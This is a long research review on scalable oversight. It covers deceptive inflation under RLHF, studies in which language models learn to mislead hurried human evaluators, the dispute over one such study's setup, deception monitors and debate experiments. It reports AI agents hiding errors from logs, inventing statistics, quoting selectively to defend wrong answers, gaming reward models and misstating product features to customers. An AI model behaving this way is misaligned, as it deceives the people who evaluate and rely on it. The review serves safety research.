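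Lang and colleagues call the range of such alternatives the ambiguity. More exactly, it is the set of changes to the return function that could come from changing the rewards on states and that average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. When the only such change is zero, the feedback determines every return up to a constant. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the other logs determine enough of the individual rewards.

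They tested the idea in four simulated cases, with r = 1 throughout:

| Case | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief built in | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% of attempts succeed | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% succeed | 90% hidden failure | Try, normal logging | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% succeed | 90% quiet success | Stop | Normal logging | Normal logging |
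| NumPy, 50% succeed | 10% quiet success | Try, verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Modeling the evaluator's belief produced the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF did so in none. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the ambiguity remained and training happened to settle on a harmless reward function. Only the NumPy results follow from the theory. The evaluator was also a program whose beliefs and choice probabilities the researchers knew exactly.

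In practice, a developer would have to estimate the evaluator's belief. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the inferred returns. If there is ambiguity, they show with another example that training could do worse than standard RLHF even with a perfect account of the belief. They suggest collecting some expensive ratings based on full observations alongside the cheap ones based on partial observations. In the CUDA example, a few comparisons in which the evaluator saw the agent's commands as well as the log could distinguish the two rewards for success, which more feedback on the log alone could not do.

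An evaluator needs no observations if they know the agent's exact policy, understand how the computer works and update their beliefs perfectly. Suppose the agent always hides errors and half its attempts succeed. This evaluator knows that a silent log means a hidden failure and values it at −5. Successes are worth 11, so the average is 3, which is the policy's true value. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true value always match for such an evaluator, who could have calculated the average without reading any logs.

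They call these conditions unrealistic, but the result helps explain what goes wrong in the other examples, where the evaluator's belief stays the same while training changes the policy. A 50% suspicion may be reasonable when the agent rarely hides errors, but it is badly wrong once the agent has learned to hide them every time. Raters who noticed the change and became more than 83% suspicious would push training back towards normal logging, at least when CUDA is worth attempting. To notice it, they would need information besides the silent logs, which look the same in either case.

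### Where real raters depart from the model

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not Boltzmann-rational and don't calculate expected returns. They regard the assumption that people do as optimistic, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also show that sometimes no way of choosing by the evaluator would teach the agent the best action. Suppose an agent can do nothing, make a superficial repair or make a thorough one. The thorough repair is best, but it sometimes fails and visibly leaves things as they were. When either repair works, the evaluator sees the same message, "done". The agent learns the superficial repair, which never fails, if the evaluator favours "done", and learns to do nothing if the evaluator marks it down.

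The model also has a single evaluator with fixed values and one fixed belief for each observation. Real projects employ many raters, who may interpret the same silence in a log differently. Raters also skim, so two people, or one person on different days, can notice different things in the same log. This breaks the assumption that a run always produces the same observation. These differences make an exact threshold such as 83% unlikely to hold outside a simulation, but they don't affect the arithmetic that links a misleading appearance to over- and underestimation.

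Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the evaluator assigns probabilities to complete sequences of computer states. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace these sequences with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. A run's true return is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. The evaluator's score is the same sum, but calculated with the strengths the evaluator believes the features have.

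This version covers a capability gap as well as an information asymmetry. In one example, an evaluator reads four blocks of code in full and believes none has a security flaw, but one does. The feedback therefore doesn't show how much the evaluator dislikes security flaws, and a reward function that favours flaws would fit it just as well.

To repair this, Lang and Forré add a fifth block that looks to the evaluator just like the one they misjudged, except that it has a flaw they notice. If the evaluator scores the new block −3 and the misjudged block 2, they must value a flaw at −5. A system that can detect the flaw they missed can then subtract 5 points from the misjudged block's score. The evaluator needs to catch only some flaws, but the developer has to know which flaws the evaluator believed were there.

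Nobody can write down all the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large AI model. One model would represent what happened, and a second would represent what the evaluator believes. The second might do this because it is an earlier, less capable version of the first, or because it is prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. The developer would learn the value of each internal feature from the second model and the human scores, then apply those values to the first model's representation of the full run.

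The proposal is simpler when the only problem is missing evidence, because one model can fill both roles. During training, the reward model would see only what the evaluator saw. An ordinary reward model may read the full record, including the hidden error, while learning from people who saw only the log, so it can learn to give hidden errors good scores. A reward model trained on only the log can't learn this, because the hidden errors aren't in its input. The hope is that when it later reads a full record, it will recognise the failure and score it as people score failures they can see.

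Lang and Forré did not test this. Their theory assumes that a person's values are a simple weighted sum of features and that the AI model represents those features in a suitable way. They also note that a model may imitate a person's mistakes in its answers while still representing the truth internally, which would make it a poor stand-in for the person's beliefs.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* also makes the simplifying assumption that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and not directly on what the agent does or says. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's money and assures them that their assets are growing when they aren't. In that case, the agent writes the observation. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a broader definition, in which the person's observations can depend on the assistant's actions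 as well as on the state.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks in free-form language. They add a monitor, a second AI model that reads the full record of the agent's actions and tries to expose deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses points for deception that the verifier confirms. In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks 1 point better than normal logging. Half the attempts fail, so a penalty of more than 2 points for each hidden failure would remove that advantage.

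The method depends on the verifier being reasonably accurate. In the theory, the monitor earns c points for correctly exposing deception, nothing for correctly reporting none, and −c for any other claim. If the verifier's average score for any claim is always within c/2 of the correct score, an honest report still earns the monitor more than a false one. Li and colleagues prove that under this condition, and with large enough penalties, the agent's best response is not to deceive. In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, their method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing test. It also raised the rate of completing tasks without deception, by up to 39.8% on a simulated shopping site. The gains persisted when a notably weaker monitor supervised a stronger agent, but the monitor could always read the full record.

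## A training run whose reward model could not read the story

In deceptive inflation, training favours a policy that looks better than it is. Researchers have tested this theory mainly on simulated evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied real people's judgments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and found that people accepted language models' wrong answers much more often after RLHF training. Three other researchers later read the code and found that the reward model had never received the stories the questions were about. The two groups disagree about what the experiment shows.

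### Three minutes with a long story

Wen and colleagues took questions from QuALITY and kept two options for each, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 531 examples of answers with arguments, then trained it by reinforcement learning against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between replies from two models.

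For the human study, the researchers hired 45 people online and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who had simply agreed with the model. Most participants were teachers, writers, editors or students. They saw the story, the question, both options, and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

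A 5,000-token story has roughly 3,750 words, so to finish it in three minutes, someone would have to read about five times faster than most people do.

| What the training rewarded | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after | Human judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
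| Programs that pass two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. People misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

The false positive rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each row. With samples of that size, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

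The trained model had become better at inventing evidence. When asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, it defended the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Someone with the story could in principle have checked it and found that the figures weren't there. The same check would not have exposed arguments built on real quotes. In one story, the Belphins are robots, but the model quoted real passages that made them sound like an alien race, and the evaluator was satisfied. A reader would have to find the passages the model left out to catch this.

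The gap was different in the programming experiment in the last row, where evaluators had the full problem and program but only ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. They usually wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the original set. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

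After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The evaluators could see the whole program, but they lacked time and perhaps skill.

### What the code left out

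Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work, and in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) they report rerunning the training with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's fine-tuned model already chose B 88.5% of the time before any reinforcement learning.

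The code suggested a reason. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of its prompt, less than a tenth of an average story. Llama 2 can take 4,096 tokens, so its context limit did not require such a short cutoff.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the short version still settled the answer. For 86 to 88% of the questions, it did not. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge of this, since it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly from the full text. But the prompt asked whether the short version settled the answer "unambiguously", so some of the questions counted as unsettled may still have allowed an informed guess.

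If 13% of questions are answerable and the model guesses on the rest, its accuracy can't exceed about 56.5% (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5). Training could therefore raise the reward only a little by making the model more accurate. It could still raise the reward by making the arguments more convincing, because the reward model had no story to check them against.

Readers of the original paper could have noticed part of this, because an appendix table lists the inputs for each stage of training and doesn't include the story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did get the opening, so readers couldn't tell from the table what each model actually received. The main text calls the procedure a standard RLHF pipeline.

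According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. Their reasoning was that people who evaluate answers about long texts rarely have time to check everything, so a reward model without the story resembles realistic supervision. The judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model, had not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the choice to withhold the story from the reward model.

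The reply is a fair defence of the reward model, although a hurried rater who can look up a quotation has more evidence than a reward model with no text. It is a weaker defence of using shortened stories, because the model also lacked the evidence for most of these questions. The experiment shows that a model learns to write arguments that fool hurried people when it usually can't know the answer and its reward model can't check it. That finding is useful, but it is weak evidence about a model that has read the story and could have told the truth.

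Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they question whether this experiment measures how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid annotators.

### What the repaired run changed

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. To fit the longer text, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. In the original setup, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

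In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but took the story away from the reward model again and shortened the other model's copy. The reward still went up, but accuracy stayed near chance. The two runs fill half of a table:

| | Reward model has the story | Reward model has no story |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model has the whole story | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Not run |
| Trained model has only the opening | Not run | Accuracy stayed near 50% |

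Both the trained model's and the reward model's access to the story differed between the two completed runs, so the gap of about 22 points can't be credited to the reward model's access alone. Most of the gap must depend on what the trained model could read. If it could read only the opening of each story, even a perfect reward model could have raised its accuracy to only about 56.5%, 15 points short of 72%. The reward model's access may have been just as necessary, since a model that can find the right answer must still be rewarded for giving it. The missing run in the top right of the table would test that.

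The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. The model started at 49% accuracy on questions with two options, which is what guessing would give, even though it had the full story. Chandna and colleagues think they hadn't fine-tuned it enough beforehand. Their detailed training curves start even lower, at 36%, presumably because many responses gave no usable answer. Early in training, some responses ran out of space before reaching one. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer in the right format.

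The groups also define reward hacking differently. Chandna and colleagues define it as reward rising while accuracy falls, and by that definition the hacking had already disappeared in the run without the full story. Wen and colleagues set out to test a hypothesis that requires only that reward improves and accuracy doesn't, and by that standard the same run still looks like reward hacking. The original drop in accuracy was only about two points, so whether a run counts as reward hacking can depend on the difference between a slight fall and no change.

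Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, which could have settled whether the arguments from these runs mislead people. Higher accuracy alone doesn't rule that out. Suppose the share of wrong answers falls from 51% to 28%, but people accept 70% of the wrong ones instead of 45%. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would fall only from 23% to 20%, and each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

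They didn't retrain the task-specific or programming models either. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Without a corrected run, nobody knows how much of the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% this explains.

As a control in the original paper, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't make errors this convincing by itself, and the quality of the reward matters. But an answer key is more reliable than an evaluator who has read the story and may have misunderstood it. The answer key also gives no credit for a persuasive argument.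 People found the resulting arguments about the stories unconvincing and often answered "unsure", which the study counted as not accepting the answer.

### Captions for a reward model that already had the picture

Sun and colleagues had a similar problem with images. Their reward model could see each picture and was trained on human comparisons of replies, but it often missed hallucinations. The model they were training exploited this by writing longer replies, which scored better without being more accurate.

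To fix this, the researchers gave the reward model more facts. Alongside the picture, it received five captions written by people or, for one set of questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. It used these both to learn from the comparisons and to score new replies. For questions with a known answer, such as yes or no, the researchers also subtracted points for wrong replies, and they added a penalty for length.

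They tested the results on LLaVA-Bench, which rates general quality relative to text-only GPT-4, and on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7 billion parameters | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13 billion parameters | 93.4 | 1.8 |
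| RLHF with added facts and penalties | 13 billion parameters | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model improved general quality considerably but did not improve the hallucination score, which rose only when the researchers added the facts and penalties. The share of answers containing a hallucination still barely changed, going from 67% after fine-tuning to 68% after the full method for the smaller trained model, and from 55% to 57% for a larger one. On 96 questions, those differences amount to one or two answers. The score probably rose because answers were better or less badly wrong, not because fewer contained hallucinations.

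The reward model had the picture in every run, so these results mainly reflect a capability gap. The captions described some of what the reward model couldn't reliably read from the image. We can't attribute the improvement to captions alone, because the last row of the table adds captions, known answers and a length penalty together. The penalty could matter on its own, since Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive replies can score well on MMHal-Bench.

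### A run that would isolate the evaluator's access

An experiment on shopping advice comes closer to changing only what the evaluator knows. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help a customer choose among three products. The chatbot always had a table of the products' features, which the customer could not see. In ordinary training, an evaluator rated the chatbot right after the conversation, while in the alternative, the evaluator first learned how the purchase had turned out.

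Liang and colleagues measured the customer's true benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $400 scored 0.8. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the evaluator knew the outcome, satisfaction and true benefit both rose.

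This is better evidence than the QuALITY experiment that a model with all the facts can learn to mislead an evaluator who lacks them. One of the trained models was Llama-2-7B, which Wen and colleagues had also used, and here it had the facts it needed to answer honestly. However, another AI model played both the customer and the evaluator during training, though a later study with real people also favoured the chatbots trained with hindsight. Also, the extra information the evaluator received was the result of a purchase, not the table the chatbot read from.

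For QuALITY, the comparison needs two training runs. The trained model reads the whole story in both, but the reward model reads it in only one. Everything else should stay the same, including the starting model, the prompts and the length of training. Both reward models should be trained on the same ratings, from people who had time to read the stories. The reward model that doesn't see the right story could receive an unrelated one of equal length, to keep the prompts comparable. Neither reward model should have a quotation checker, because it would reveal part of the text.

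A third run should reward correct answers directly, to check that the model can learn the task. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) included such runs alongside runs rewarded by AI judges, using judges and trained models of different sizes. A model of 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 points when rewarded for matching the known answers, so its failure to improve under an AI judge was due to the judge. A model of 0.5 billion parameters made no clear gain even with the known answers, so its lack of progress could not be attributed to the judge. Results from the repaired QuALITY code are ambiguous in the same way when the models don't have the full story.

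The experiment should also vary the reward model's skill. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the stronger judge accepted an answer that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, although it had everything it needed to do the sum. A weak reward model might gain little from reading 5,000 tokens of story, so a null result with one small model wouldn't show that access to the story is unimportant.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers a suitable way to score the evaluator. It uses true accuracy only for measurement, not for training, and rates the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both the wrong answers the judge accepts and the right answers it rejects.

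Finally, people who don't know which run an answer came from should judge the answers, some with three minutes and others with no limit. If the reward model's access matters, the run without it should improve less in accuracy as its reward rises, and people should accept more of its wrong answers. If accuracy reaches 72% anyway, true answers may be easier to argue for, even to a reward model that can't check them. If people accept more of that run's wrong answers only when their time is limited, that would mean someone who read the story could still detect the errors.

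Chandna and colleagues used eight A100 processors for about three days per run, or 576 processor-hours, and their academic budget did not cover another ablation. Doing three runs for each of the four cells in the table, plus three with known answers, would take about 8,600 processor-hours, a small amount for a company that trains its own models.

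## Debates judged without the passage or the picture

When a reward model can't read the story, it can give a high score to an invented statistic because nothing in the process contradicts it. Debate adds an opponent that can challenge such claims. Two models with the same evidence argue for different answers and can attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks an answer. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always trusts it will be right only half of the time.

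In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that surpass them at a task. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Since most AI systems in 2018 were worse than people at most tasks, they suggested hiding information from the judge, so that the debaters would have more knowledge than the judge instead of better reasoning.

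### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six. The program claiming the false digit could pick misleading pixels but couldn't change them. The judge, a small neural network, then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the six pixels better.

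The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six of them. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when they were random, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images when the debaters chose them. The researchers played nine games per image, one for each possible lie, and the honest debater had to win all nine to win the image. This helps offset the advantage the judge gets from choosing between two digits instead of ten.

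The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the exact rules. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong one, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Successful lies mostly involved a few confusions, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. An honest debater could have refuted that lie by showing a blank pixel where an 8 needs ink, but the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke.

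The programs made no arguments beyond naming a digit, so the judge did better because it had better evidence. Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the picture showed a cat or a dog and each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. If Alice says that a spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal the spot and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take her claim as true. In informal play, lying proved extremely difficult. The method depends on the judge being able to trust what the debaters reveal, and the researchers point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

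### Stories that judges could search, and stories they couldn't

The first tests with long texts found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three short quotes. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could search the whole story and click on a quote to go to its place in the text.

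With only the story, the crowdworkers answered 62.5% to 70.2% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Quotes raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments to the quotes lowered it to between 67.7% and 71.7%. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 crowdworkers said that they had ignored the arguments, some only after finding them misleading.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments so the writers could answer each other, and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotes, 72.8% with the arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. These differences were not statistically significant.

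A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the judge could not read the story. They recruited 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, to argue over QuALITY questions and judge each other's debates. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote and short quotes from the story, which the software highlighted to show they were word for word. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

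The judges needed little of the story. An average debate revealed 3.5% of it and an average consultancy 5.8%. Consultants quoted more, probably because a judge has less reason to believe a claim when no opponent can challenge it. Even so, consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote.

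Accuracy understates how badly judges did in consultancies. A judge scored log₂(p), where p was the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested. Human debates averaged −0.89, but human consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 a judge would get for answering 50% at the start. A judge who is usually right can still score this badly by being too confident. Someone who always claims 95% confidence and is right 74% of the time averages about −1.18 before the deductions for extra rounds.

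Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 made the arguments. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted far less of the story than people did and was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

### How verified quotes work

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one a second model rated most persuasive. The debaters marked passages as quotations, and software labelled each quote as verified if the same words appeared in the story and unverified if they didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes.

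The check covers only wording, so a real line taken out of context still passes, and the opposing debater has to quote the line that came next. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without any check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right, and a blind judge couldn't tell which story was real.

| Study | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | One side argues | Both sides argue |
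|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it for 90 seconds, plus quotes | 72.3% to 74.0% | Not tested | 67.7% to 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it for up to 5 minutes, plus quotes | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Debaters' quotes only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Debaters' quotes only | 60%, without quotes | 78% | 88% |

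The table gives accuracy for human judges, but Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges. These scored 48% with only the question and the two answers, 54% with consultancy, 76% with debate and 92.5% with the full story. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the lowest and highest scores, while consultancy closed about 13%. Khan and colleagues didn't test human judges with the story, so there is no equally good comparison for people. They instead used the 89% that Pang and colleagues had measured on the hard questions. They expected people to do better than that on the questions Khan and colleagues had selected, which excluded those that had divided careful readers.

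*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (the self-play study) lists three explanations from Michael and colleagues for why debate helped in the later studies but not in the earlier ones: their debates could run longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't read the story at all. Later results count against the first two. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could take part in the debate, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut AI debates from three rounds to one. That leaves the judges' lack of access to the story as the most likely explanation, though skilled human debaters might make better use of extra rounds and questions than AI models did.

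If so, debate helps a blind judge largely by supplying the right passages. According to Kenton and colleagues, judges in one of Khan's follow-up tests did better with the quotes alone than with the quotes and arguments together. The crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with the story showed the same pattern. But the opponent still matters for choosing the quotes, because a single dishonest debater would leave out the passage that settles the question.

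When Khan and colleagues selected harder for persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, while consultants improved more at defending wrong ones. Michael and colleagues regard consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because in both a single model tries to win the approval of someone who can't check its answer. On that view, the theory of deceptive inflation would predict the consultancy result. However, neither study trained models on the judges' verdicts, so they show how selecting for persuasiveness affects arguments but not how training would affect a model.

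### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the debaters have no hidden evidence to pass on to the judge. They used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. One of these was QuALITY, another asked about Wikipedia articles, and the third had very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation of the answer as the hidden text. Five more sets covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden from the judge. The ninth had college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see.

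Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Each judge also answered the questions without help, and on the first three sets it did so both with and without the article.

Every judge did best when it had the article. The weaker judges did better reading it themselves than hearing two stronger models argue about it. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest. The table compares debate with answering directly, which means answering without the article when it is hidden.

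| Judge | Article hidden | Text questions, nothing hidden | Image questions, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

(A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate made no difference.)

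The middle column is the fairest test of argument, and its most informative rows are GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself. For the two judges of intermediate ability, debate brought a small benefit or none. The image result is weaker evidence than it looks because only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images. The judge had the same picture and the same ability as the debaters, so their arguments could add little to what it could work out itself. The study didn't test whether debate would help a weaker judge to read a picture that everyone can see.

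When the judge failed on questions with nothing hidden, it often had the information it needed. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly and found that it had made a mistake in logic in 11 of them. Often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in the opposing argument. A judge can use a verified quote to settle what a story says without much effort, but a correct objection to a proof helps only if the judge can follow it.

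When the article was hidden, judges also became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, whereas accuracy on the other text questions hardly changed. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on what debaters write when the judges can't see the source. They also suggest that results elsewhere may have been weak because developers train models extensively to answer questions but probably not to judge debates, so some training in judging might help.

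The researchers also ran a test closer to how people use AI models, in which the consultant argued for the answer it believed instead of an assigned one. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, so a judge who always agreed would also have scored 88%. Judges came fairly close to always agreeing, and right and wrong consultants convinced them about equally. When a second model had to oppose the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones, and their overall accuracy on these questions was lower than with the consultant alone. The better method therefore depends on how much worse it is to reward a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

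### Two models describe a picture to a blind judge

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) hid pictures, rather than text, from the judge. Four vision-language models answered questions about images, and whenever two of them disagreed, each defended its own answer. The judge, a language model that can't process images, was given the question, the arguments and each debater's description of the image.

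Each column of the table covers the questions on which one model disagreed with at least one other. "Alone" is that model's own accuracy, in per cent, and the other two rows show how often the judge reached the right answer.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo-D | Molmo-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 55.0 | 45.2 | 37.7 | 30.7 |
| Consultancy | 59.9 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 46.5 |
| Debate | 60.5 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

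The jump of almost 29 points for Molmo-O mostly reflects the quality of its opponents. It was the weakest of the four models, so a judge could improve on it a great deal just by siding with the other model. Qwen2.5-VL is a better benchmark because it was the strongest. A judge who knew this and always sided with it would have been right in 55.0% of its debates. The blind judge was right in 60.5%, a gain of 5.5 points.

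Adhikari and Lapata didn't test a judge that could see the image, so nobody knows how much accuracy their judge lost by not seeing it. In the QuALITY experiments, AI judges that had the story scored 92.5%, which shows how far debate fell short. Adhikari and Lapata's 60% could be close to the best possible score on questions that had divided the models, or far below it. To find out, they could show the image to a vision-language model of similar reasoning ability and have it judge the same disagreements, with and without the debaters' arguments. The result would depend on whether the model used the image. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, AI judges gained at most about 4 points from having the image.

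The judge could not see the images, but it had 32 billion parameters and extra training in reasoning, while the debaters had 7 billion parameters each. Some of the questions were mathematical, and once a debater had described the diagram correctly, the judge may have been better than either debater at solving the problem. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of missing evidence fairly well, but it is a poor model of a person supervising a more intelligent system.

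The judge also had nothing comparable to a verified quote. A vision-language model can describe a cat that isn't in the image, whereas a debater in the pixel game couldn't lie about a pixel. The judge could check whether each debater's arguments matched that debater's description and whether the claims were plausible, but neither check would catch a consistent mistake. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description could mislead the judge. One remedy would be to let each debater show the judge a small piece of the image, but this would require a judge that can see.

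Debates took place only when two models disagreed, so a mistake that both made never reached the judge. The formal model in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has a similar limitation, because it assumes that when two consultants end up agreeing, the judge almost always accepts their answer. The blind judge's verdicts were still useful for training. Adhikari and Lapata fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on the judge's explanations, and its average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.5%, measured each time on a set of questions it hadn't trained on.

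### Is a hidden passage a fair substitute for greater ability?

Giving the story to the judge of a QuALITY debate would remove the judge's disadvantage, but no document would let an amateur follow a new proof in an unfamiliar field. Kenton and colleagues call the restriction on the judge artificial for this reason, and they doubt that people supervising a superhuman system will have anything like the quote tool. They also note that extra rounds of debate did not improve results on QuALITY. The theory behind debate relies on debaters exposing the flaws in each other's arguments, and the experiments barely test this if the first few quotes settle most questions.

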